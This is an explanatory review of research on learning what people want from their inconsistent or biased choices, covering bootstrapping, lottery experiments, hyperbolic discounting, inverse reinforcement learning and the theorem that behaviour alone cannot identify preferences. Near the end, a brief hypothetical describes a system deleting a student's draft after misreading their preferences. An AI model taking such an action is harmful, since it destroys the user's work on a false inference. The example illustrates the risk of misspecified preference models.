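People who defend professional discretion reply that a judge in the courtroom notices things that are not in the file. Karelaia and Hogarth's data provide some evidence for this. Experts' departures from their own formulas carried more true information than novices' did (C, the measure of this, was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices). C was also higher when people had to work out the relevant facts for themselves than when a researcher supplied them. Even so, in all these groups the average loss from inconsistency was greater than the gain from insight. There may still be an unusually perceptive judge whose exceptions are worth keeping, and a court could look for one by comparing her exceptions with what the defendants went on to do.

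A better argument for discretion is that judges may have different aims. Suppose one judge gives more weight than her colleagues to whether a defendant will lose his job in jail. If we measure her decisions only by crime, they will look like poor forecasts, even though she may have forecast well and cared about something else. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that anyone making such a comparison has to be clear about what the decision-maker is trying to achieve.

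The usual argument for removing inconsistency is that a defendant's freedom should not depend on which judge is on duty, so officials should settle their aims openly and apply them to everyone. This argument is strong for officials, because they decide for others under a shared law. It is much weaker for the woman choosing a home for her father, because nobody else is entitled to the same decision from her.

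### From forecasts to choices with nothing to check

Goldberg meant bootstrapping for situations where nobody has recorded the outcomes. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who rarely learns what happened to the people who rang. He reasoned that if formulas predict better than people wherever researchers can check, they probably do so in these situations too. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer concluded that one could apply the method "blindly" when information about outcomes is missing or vague.

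But each caller will either attempt suicide or not, even if the psychologist never hears about it. If she gives the same caller two different ratings on the same evidence, they cannot both be the best estimate, so at least some of the variation must be error. In the care-home case there may be no such fact. Some of what the woman cares about will have an outcome, such as whether her father falls at night, but no outcome will settle how much his safety should count against her promise to him.

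In Tucker's equation, G, Rₑ and C all compare something with the correct answer, so without a correct answer only Rₛ, the measure of consistency, is left. A perfect Rₛ doesn't show that the judgments are good, because someone could achieve it by rating every caller according to the length of her surname.

The argument can still work for preferences if a settled preference takes the place of the correct answer. Suppose the woman has one throughout, and each answer reports it with an independent random error. Averaging n answers then divides the variance of the error by n, so pooling brings a learner closer to what she wants. If she has no settled preference, the average does not estimate anything. The same goes for moral questions that people answer differently from one week to the next. We cannot use bootstrapping studies to determine which situation she is in, because they all use tasks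 with a correct answer.

The method may work less well when the right answer is less definite. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that it was more successful against objective criteria than against subjective ones. This finding is only suggestive, because subjective criteria are also less reliable measures, and an unreliable measure can hide a real improvement.

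Consistency can have other benefits. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes discusses how a formula helped to decide which bullet the Denver police should use. It weighted each consideration equally, so everyone could see how much each one counted. Consistency also protects a chooser from the money pump, a series of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences to take someone's money. These are good reasons to want consistency, but they don't show that equal weights were right for Denver, and no later event could have shown that they were.

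### What people do when they see their own inconsistencies

Nielsen and Rehbeck looked for mistakes by using each person's own rules as the standard, which meant they didn't need an outcome to check. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates, and first showed them rules for choosing between lotteries. Accepting a rule meant having a choice made for them according to it, for real money. They were also shown the opposite of each rule, to catch people who would agree to anything. On average, about 85 per cent accepted each sensible rule and 11 per cent accepted its opposite.

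Participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Accepted it | Accepted it, then broke it | Conflicts: changed choices | Conflicts: dropped rule | Conflicts: left as they were |
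|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Keep your favourite when another option disappears | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Keep your ranking when one payoff common to both lotteries changes | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep your ranking when both lotteries are mixed with a third | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
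| Take the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The third column gives the share of those who accepted a rule and broke it at least once. The last three columns leave out a few mixed responses. Accepting a rule made people no more likely to follow it. They changed their choices in 47 per cent of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left both unchanged in 37 per cent.

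The top row is closest to the care-home case. When people saw that they had chosen differently between the same two lotteries, they nearly always changed a choice, and nobody gave up the rule. This is probably the best direct evidence that people regard their own reversals as mistakes. But the lotteries were worth at most $30, so people had little reason to feel torn.

Some people will also change a choice to fit any rule they are shown. People who had accepted an opposite rule changed their choice to fit it in 20 per cent of conflicts, so the fair test is whether people change their choices to fit sensible rules more often than that. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) ran this test separately for each rule on the original data and found a clear difference only for transitivity and for keeping one's favourite when another option disappears. Hardly anyone had accepted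 the opposite of choosing the same way each time, so there was almost nothing to compare that rule with.

They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about a disappearing option. On average, people who had broken the rule corrected 21 per cent of their violations, while those who had broken its opposite corrected 7 per cent. The effect persisted but was far smaller than in the laboratory. Of the participants, 78 per cent had accepted the rule and 51 per cent its opposite, so at least 29 per cent must have accepted both, and many of them can't have thought carefully about either.

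Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) object in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the original design favours the rules, because the absurd opposite rules make the sensible ones look good and only people who had accepted a rule got the chance to revise. They dropped the opposite rules, let all 237 participants revise, and used lotteries where people might have a reason to break the rules.

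One of their pairs illustrates such a reason. Both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only a 38 per cent chance. The first is therefore slightly better by any ordinary standard. But a single draw decides both, and in a fifth of draws the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would hate to miss €30 in this way could deliberately choose the second.

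About a quarter of the behaviour they recorded consisted of violations they could classify clearly. They judged 70 per cent of these to be intentional and 30 per cent to be mistakes. The 70 per cent may be too high, because they counted a violation as intentional if the person broke a rule, did not accept it in the end and kept breaking it. That includes people who never understood the rule or could not be bothered to reconsider.

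The 47 per cent and 30 per cent figures measure different quantities, because each team chose lotteries that suited its question. Together they suggest that people reject many of their inconsistent choices but stand by many others, and that having a reason for a choice affects whether they stand by it. A system that corrected every inconsistency would therefore override many choices that people would defend if asked.

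### Choices that go round in circles

Circular choices look like the clearest mistakes. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Between neighbouring gambles, some people usually took the bigger prize, because the chances looked much the same. When the gambles were far apart in the series, they usually took the better chance, so their usual choices formed a circle.

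Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that such circles can arise by chance from rankings that are always transitive. Suppose a person ranks three options A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. She then chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and she chooses B over C and C over A just as often. Her usual choices form a circle, although her ranking is transitive every day.

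This explanation can be tested. No transitive ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, or reverse all three, so on any day either one or two of the three preferences hold. Their probabilities must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. The total for the person above is exactly 2, which is within the limit. If each probability were 75 per cent, the total would be 2.25, and shifting between transitive rankings could not explain it. Regenwetter and his co-authors found that shifting transitive rankings could account for most of the data, both Tversky's and their own.

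This is a weak test with three options, since two thirds of all possible combinations of probabilities would pass. It is much stricter with the five gambles that Tversky used. Passing the test also does not show why the ranking shifts, or whether the person would want it to stop shifting.

This affects how to read the table above. The participants answered the lottery questions in random order, so some of the circles could have come from a ranking that changed between questions. When people saw the three choices together, they could apply their current ranking to all of them. Changing a choice would then show that they wanted their choices to be consistent, but not that the earlier choice differed from what they preferred at the time.

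A learner given only the choices cannot make this distinction. In the example with shifting rankings, each option wins half its comparisons overall, so a logit model gives all three the same score. A system using those scores would treat the person as indifferent, although she has a clear favourite every day.

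## Predictable biases and how to model them

Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose the woman in the care-home case says yes straight after an exhausting visit and no at other times, and on reflection trusts her calmer answers more. If six of the ten questions follow a visit, she says yes six times. If a member of staff always asks her as she leaves, she says yes all ten times. Asking a thousand more times in the same way would only make a learner more certain of the wrong answer.

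The logit model allows for errors, but between two options it never makes the worse one more likely. If a bias leads someone to choose the worse option most of the time, a logit learner therefore infers that they prefer it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

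### Rewards that lose value with delay

Evans and colleagues focus on hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. In a simple version, a reward's value is its size divided by (1 + the delay in days).

| Choice | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10 | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 now, or 10 in three days | 6/1 = 6 | 10/4 = 2.5 | the 6 |
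| 6 in five days, or 10 in eight days | 6/6 = 1 | 10/9 = 1.11 | the 10 |

The rewards are three days apart in both rows, and only the wait for the first differs. With these numbers, she switches from the 10 to the 6 when the 6 is three and a half days away. She can therefore decide on Monday to wait for the 10 and then take the 6 on Saturday, having learned nothing in between.

Suppose a learner has data only on her choices when the 6 is available immediately. If she follows the logit model with these discounted values, she takes the 6 about 97 per cent of the time. A learner that ignores delay will assign the 6 a utility 3.5 higher than the 10's, and will choose the 6 for her even when both rewards are days away and she would rather wait for the 10.

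A more careful learner might allow for impatience but assume that each day of delay cuts a reward's value by the same percentage. To explain why she prefers 6 now to 10 in three days, the daily cut must be almost 16% or more. At that rate, £1,000 in thirty days is worth only about £6 today, whereas under her actual formula it is worth about £32. A system that managed her savings using this estimate would save almost nothing for her. It would also wrongly predict that she prefers 6 in five days to 10 in eight, because with a constant rate only the three-day gap matters.

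Whether taking the 6 is a mistake depends on which choice the person stands by. Someone who planned to save and then spent the money may regret spending it, or may decide that the plan was too strict. She may also have two conflicting desires that are both hers. Evans and colleagues settle this by assuming that what a person values is the reward before discounting.

### Inferring the bias and the preference together

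Evans and colleagues tested their approach on a grid-world, a small map on which a simulated person walks to lunch. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice takes the shortest path to the café, but it runs past a doughnut shop and she eats there instead. This is a poor route whichever food she prefers, because she never reaches the café and the other doughnut shop is closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts.

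Alice and Beth both discount hyperbolically. Alice is naive, meaning she expects her preferences to stay the same, so she does not foresee that the doughnuts will tempt her once they are close. Beth is sophisticated, meaning she correctly predicts her own later choices and plans around them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that in some settings every sophisticated plan must leave some choices to chance, so a learner could easily mistake the resulting behaviour for noise.

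The learner in Evans and colleagues' study starts with many possible people, each defined by a combination of tastes, beliefs about which places are open, strength of discounting, amount of random error, and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). For each combination, the learner calculates how likely that person would be to take the observed walk, then uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the combinations that make the walk likely.

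From Alice's walk, the learner concludes that she is either very error-prone or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she stopped at the doughnut shop. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's walk is that she was heading there without knowing it was shut. The learner weighs both explanations against each other.

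In one test, the same person has lunch three times, twice at the doughnut shop and once at the café. The learner gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour she took to get there looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. A learner that doesn't model hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as noise.

Evans and colleagues then showed the three lunches to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is hard to distinguish from an even split. The result still counts against the idea that people simply assume others like best what they choose most often, since nearly everyone would then have said doughnuts.

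In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's walks, and gave the highest ratings to those that mentioned temptation. But they had already seen two lunches that suggested a preference for the café. When other people wrote their own explanations without that background, they more often mentioned ordinary tastes or false beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop. So people use temptation to explain behaviour mainly when they have other evidence of what the person wants, and a learner would probably need such evidence too.

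In these experiments, the method's inferences about a simple cartoon roughly matched people's. This doesn't establish that the method recovers what a real person values, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than other people's guesses.

### Biases that reveal more than good judgement

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They used simulated people because a real person's true reward function isn't available to check the answer against.

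Each simulated person planned with a version of the Bellman equation, a standard formula for planning ahead, in which one part had been changed. The standard equation sets the value of a situation equal to the reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of whatever that action leads to. For instance, putting less weight on the future produces a short-sighted person, and exaggerating the chances of good outcomes produces an optimist. A learner that was given the exact bias had to infer which of 64 reward functions each simulated person had.

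For seven of the eight departures from rationality, including hyperbolic discounting, the learner did better at one or more strengths of the bias than it did with a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made the learner do worse, so the result does not mean that more bias is generally better.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the result with the example of a driver. A far-sighted driver might take the same path through traffic whether or not she likes speed, because that path is best either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she likes speed, so her driving shows whether she does.

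The choice between 6 and 10 shows the same effect. Suppose a learner knows that someone follows the discounting formula but not how much she values each reward. If she did not discount, she would always take the larger reward, and the learner could infer only that she values it more. But she switches when the smaller reward is three and a half days away, and at that point the two discounted values must be equal. The larger reward is therefore worth (1 + 6.5)/(1 + 3.5), or about 1.67, times as much as the smaller, which is the true ratio of 10 to 6.

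The learner does not need to know exactly how strongly she discounts. It would estimate the ratio at 1.55 if its formula counted each day of delay as half a day, and at 1.75 if it counted each day as two. The estimate stays between 1 and 1.86 whatever strength the learner assumes, so it always gets the order right. Chan and colleagues similarly found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength could outperform one that treated the bias as random error.

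Treating a bias as random error sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the learner's initial estimates. This is a strong reason to model biases, but the best results depend on specifying the person's bias in advance. Real people have several biases at once, and their behaviour alone may not reveal which ones.

### Misjudging how rational someone is

A simpler remedy is to keep the logit model and adjust its rationality level, the number that multiplies every utility in the formula. At zero, the person chooses at random, and as the number rises, she more reliably chooses the option with the highest utility. Developers often just set it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead estimated it by giving people a known goal and measuring how well they pursued it.

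Research has found that overestimating someone's rationality is worse than underestimating it. Suppose A is truly better than B by 2 units, but the person slips and picks B. If the learner assumes a rationality level of 1, this slip has a 12 per cent probability under the true utilities. If it assumes a level of 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip makes the learner almost rule out the true utilities. If the learner instead underestimates the rationality of someone who never errs, the true utilities still fit that person's choices as well as any others, and the learner just takes longer to become confident.

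Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether a fitted rationality level could replace a model of a bias. In simulations, fitting the level helped with short-sighted people and people who judge an experience mainly by its best moment, but not with optimists. The best level for an optimist varied with her goal, so a level estimated from one goal did not carry over to another. Even where fitting helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the true bias.

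A lower rationality level only weakens the learner's conclusions. If someone takes an immediate 6 over a later 10 nearly every time, a logit learner with any rationality level above zero will infer that she prefers the 6, though with less confidence at lower levels.

The fitted level also affects which questions to ask. When simulated people were very error-prone, the learner gained more from asking them to choose between two options than from watching them do a whole task. This held even when they were equally error-prone at both, though in practice one is often harder than the other. In a small study with real users, Ghosal and colleagues made the controls slippery to make routes hard to demonstrate. Fitting the level improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference to what it inferred from simple comparisons, which people already answered well.

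That study had only seven users, so it provides little evidence about the size of the benefit. The method also requires giving someone a known goal and counting her errors, which can work in a driving simulator. But nobody can tell the woman in the care-home case how much to value her promise to her father and then check how well she chooses.

### People who are still learning

The examples so far assume that each person's tastes and biases stay the same. But suppose the woman said no four times and then yes six times, because she was gradually finding out how much help her father needs. Her latest answers are better evidence of what she wants than her average answer. If the six yeses had come first, her latest answers would point towards no. A logit learner that ignores the order would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

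*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows that changes in a person's behaviour can be informative. In its example, someone presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana. If the choice of button doesn't affect which fruit comes out, a person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices reveal nothing. A person who doesn't know it might press the first button, get an apple, and then press it again if she likes apples or switch if she doesn't. An observer who sees the fruit can infer her taste from her next press.

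However, the observer has to model the person as someone who is learning. In a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan's observer started with a 4 per cent chance of choosing the right one. When it wrongly assumed that the person's behaviour was stable, its chance was only slightly higher after 181 demonstrations. When it correctly assumed that she was learning, it usually did well, even if it had some details of how she learned wrong.

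Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can and cannot infer about the preferences of an agent that is still learning them. Their motivating example is a film recommender whose user tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. The recommender sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

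Suppose first that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average difference between her enjoyment and what she would have got from always watching her best genre shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by simply assuming that her best genre is the one she watched last. The total enjoyment lost by following this rule is at most her own total loss plus a small constant.

But no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much she likes the other genres. Once she has settled on thrillers, she may never show whether comedies are a close second or she can't stand them. A recommender could then serve her well on an ordinary evening but have no basis for choosing what to suggest when she has run out of thrillers.

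The result is different if she chooses according to a logit model based on her current estimates of each genre, and those estimates become accurate over time. She then still watches her less favoured genres occasionally, and more often the more she likes them. The observer can infer how much she likes each genre relative to the others from its share of her viewing. Removing her apparent mistakes would destroy the evidence about every genre except her favourite.

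These proofs assume that she has fixed tastes and is discovering them. If watching thrillers instead gives her a taste for them, her early choices were not errors about a preference she already had.

### What language models assume about people

Many systems now interpret people's choices with a language model instead of an explicit formula. Nobody writes down such a model's assumptions about human behaviour, so researchers have to test for them. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, and compared the predictions with real choices on 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

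The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The first column of figures gives the correlation with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value (average payout).

| Predictions by | Correlation with highest expected value | Correlation with people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
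| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value, so every model overestimated how closely people follow it. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen. When the models did not reason step by step, their predictions matched neither people's choices nor expected value well, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities completely.

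"Rational" here means only maximising expected value. Someone who takes a sure $5 over an even chance of $10.50 gives up 25 cents on average, but she may sensibly dislike risk. The study therefore shows that the models underestimated how far people depart from expected value, and some of those departures are preferences rather than errors.

A second task tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. In each of 47 decisions, someone chose a bag of sweets. The models ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, which correlated at 0.98 with a model that assumes the chooser is roughly rational.

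People tend to assume that others choose rationally, at least when nothing in the situation suggests temptation or a false belief. This makes the assumption hard to notice. An assistant that takes a user's choices at face value will seem sensible to most observers, even when those choices come from a bias.

Later tests gave broadly similar results, though few of them measure the same thing. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of participants in business experiments and found that the models were more rational than people on average. When forecasting stable demand, people overreacted to recent changes, and the models overreacted less. But when demand was unstable, people came closer to the ideal reaction than any of the four models did.

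The beauty contest, a guessing game, tests assumptions about other people more directly. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected others to do the same, they would all pick 0. Real people usually stop reasoning well before that, so a player who expects perfect reasoning guesses too low. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on this game and found that the models overestimated people's strategic sophistication.

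*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) played 20 models against records of human players in the same game. The best won 17 per cent of sessions, which is not necessarily a bad result because each game has several players. Newer models had no clear advantage. GPT-4.1 won 17 per cent, Claude Opus 5 won 16 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10 per cent. Across a wider set of prediction tasks, the leading general-purpose models also made people look too alike. Their predictions had only 53 to 70 per cent of the spread in real answers, while a model trained on data from psychology experiments reached 93 per cent.

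*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) looks at the choices models make for themselves, using gambles given to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with expected value at 0.86 or more, compared with 0.14 for people. The gap is so wide partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The result also doesn't show that these models expect people to choose the same way, since a model could maximise expected value itself and still predict correctly that a person won't.

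Language models have biases too. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Each question also described the circumstances, such as buying a small treat or making a routine purchase. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the expensive product when the description suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Using larger models or step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect.

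People's choices shift in the same direction as the models'. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, this happens because people buying for pleasure care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure these changes, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and description showed both. A developer who used these models to stand in for shoppers could therefore get the direction of a bias right and still mispredict how people would respond to a change in price.

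## Whether behaviour can separate preferences from errors

The methods in the last section work only if somebody specifies in advance which biases a person might have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own for a learner to work out both what people want and where they go wrong.

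### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function paired with a behavioural model that turns the reward function into actions. A pair is compatible with someone's behaviour if the model, given the reward function, produces exactly what she does. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they suppose that the learner already knows what she would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

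Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour under some behavioural model. The one-line proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a model that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour. Observed behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Paul Christiano had raised the problem in a 2015 post, "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites the post and the theorem to support the claim that even infinite data cannot reveal the true reward function if the behavioural model could be anything.

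If the woman in the care-home case always says yes after a bad visit and no after a good one, and the learner knows this, at least five explanations fit her answers.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | Best advice after a good visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | To say yes after bad visits and no after good ones | Picks what she wants most | No |
| Anti-rational | The exact reverse | Picks what she wants least | Yes |
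| Indifferent | Nothing, since every outcome is worth zero to her | Follows a fixed habit | Either |
| Lulled by good visits | The care home | Well after bad visits, badly after good ones | Yes |
| Worn down by bad visits | For her father to stay at home | Well after good visits, badly after bad ones | No |

All five pairs predict every answer she will give. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the top three degenerate, and can construct them for anybody. For the fully rational pair, they assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. For the anti-rational pair, they negate that reward function and assume the person always picks the worst option. For the indifferent pair, they set every reward to zero and copy the person's behaviour into the model.

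Nobody would take the anti-rational explanation seriously. But the woman's brother and sister might well argue about the last two.

Armstrong and Mindermann then ask how much a system could lose by acting without knowing the reward function. They use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the difference between what a system achieves and the best it could have achieved. If yes and no are each worth something between −1 and 1 to the woman, the largest possible regret is 2, from choosing an option worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A system that always gives the same answer risks that regret. A system that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no other strategy has a lower worst case. In general, whatever a system does, some reward function gives it at least half of the maximum regret.

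This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including ones where she wants the opposite of everything she pursues. It doesn't estimate how badly a real system would do.

### Why simpler explanations are no better

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This preference, known as Occam's razor, normally gets round theorems of this kind, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it fails here.

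They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In every compatible pair, running the behavioural model on the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The degenerate pairs come very close to this minimum, since each consists of that description plus a line or two of code.

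A reasonable pair has to describe the behaviour and identify the errors in it. Identifying the errors takes only a few extra words in the care-home example, but would take far more for a whole life. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full account would have to specify how large the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most prone to it.

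Several kinds of evidence support the conjecture that a reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones. People in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. Some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. And thousands of years of thought about human rationality have not produced a simple procedure for working out what people want from what they do. This evidence makes the conjecture plausible, but the failure to find a simple procedure does not prove that none exists.

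An explanation of someone's behaviour pairs a set of preferences with a way of acting on them. If one pair fits her behaviour, so does its mirror image, in which she wants the opposite and pursues it as badly as possible. The two pairs take nearly the same number of bits to describe, though favouring simpler explanations may still help a little to separate them. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so if reversing the signs took ten bits, the mirror image would start out about a thousand times less likely. However, the same rule would favour the pairs in which she is fully rational or indifferent to everything over the reasonable pair if, as conjectured, they are much shorter.

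The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair took a single character, but they would first have to know which pair was reasonable.

Other ways of measuring simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs are still among the simplest when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function, or only the behavioural model, doesn't exclude them either, because each pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but would allow mixtures that treat the person as fully rational in some situations and indifferent in others.

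### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

The theorem rules out inferring preferences from behaviour alone. It leaves open how well a learner can do with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely, or what counts as a mistake, and nobody could deduce them from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

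Every method described so far relies on such an assumption. The logit model assumes that the option a person chooses more often is the one she prefers. Evans and colleagues assumed that what people really value is a reward before discounting. The theorem shows that collecting more choices can't prove either assumption right, though it doesn't show that either is wrong.

In the woman's case, a useful assumption would have to decide between the last two explanations in the table. The learner could ask her which answers she regrets. If she regrets saying no, good visits seem to lull her. But her reports are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too, and under some behavioural model she regrets things she was right to do. The learner therefore has to assume that her reports are sincere and well judged.

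Most people would grant that assumption, at least when she is calm and informed. It worked well enough for the lottery players, who usually corrected their own reversals, but it works less well if her regrets change along with her answers. She may regret the noes on bad evenings and the yeses on good ones, and the learner then needs a further assumption about which evenings to trust. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

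Another candidate is the intuitions people share about mistakes. People constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

In one example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call.

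Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we could tell what she is after by looking at how she decides. If her reasoning uses the cards, she is after the money, and if it uses Bob's manner, she is after Bob. Evidence about how someone reaches a choice can therefore reveal what the choice alone does not. But an observer would first need to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that also takes assumptions.

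Shared intuitions are very useful for ruling out degenerate explanations. Nobody who knew the woman would think she wanted the reverse of everything she chose. A language model is trained on people's writing, which contains many such judgements, so it can probably rule out these explanations too. But intuitions help much less in deciding whether good visits lull her or bad ones wear her down, because sensible people could disagree about that.

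Developers can also restrict the learner to a short list of possible biases. In a post on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans show how much the learner's conclusions depend on that list. They simulate someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. One learner assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random errors. After six days of delay, it is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she does it, the learner returns to roughly its original estimate, because it now attributes all her behaviour to random error. Another learner allows for hyperbolic discounting and never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

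The restriction helps only if the true cause is on the list. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that tried to explain this by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A system acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

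The learner's model might also leave out things other than bias. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them. If the model doesn't account for forgetting, the learner may infer that she likes resetting passwords.

Steinhardt and Evans explain that choosing between models by how well they predict behaviour can favour one that is wrong about what a person wants. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work will predict 99 per cent of her actions correctly. A model with the right goal should predict all of them, but a small error about how the work leads to the goal could easily push its accuracy below 99 per cent.

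A more accurate account of the cause doesn't always predict better. Steinhardt and Evans call it reasonable to expect that a learner that has inferred the right goal will predict finer details, such as which parts of the work she does most carefully. But they note that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models that represented grammar.

### Learning the biases from data

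Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could discover a person's biases without being given a list of them. They simulated people moving around small maps where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Counting versions with and without random errors, there were twelve kinds of simulated person.

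Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how each kind of demonstrator turned a map and its rewards into moves. To get around the theorem, they assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, they supplied none but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it to fit the demonstrations.

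The table shows how much of the available reward a system earned by pursuing what each learner inferred. The last column gives the share of an optimal demonstrator's moves that the learner predicted on maps with the walls rearranged.

| Learner | Reward earned, average of all demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67% | 87% | 61% |
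| Network that assumes the logit model | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network that learns the bias, some rewards known | 90% | 87% | 62% |
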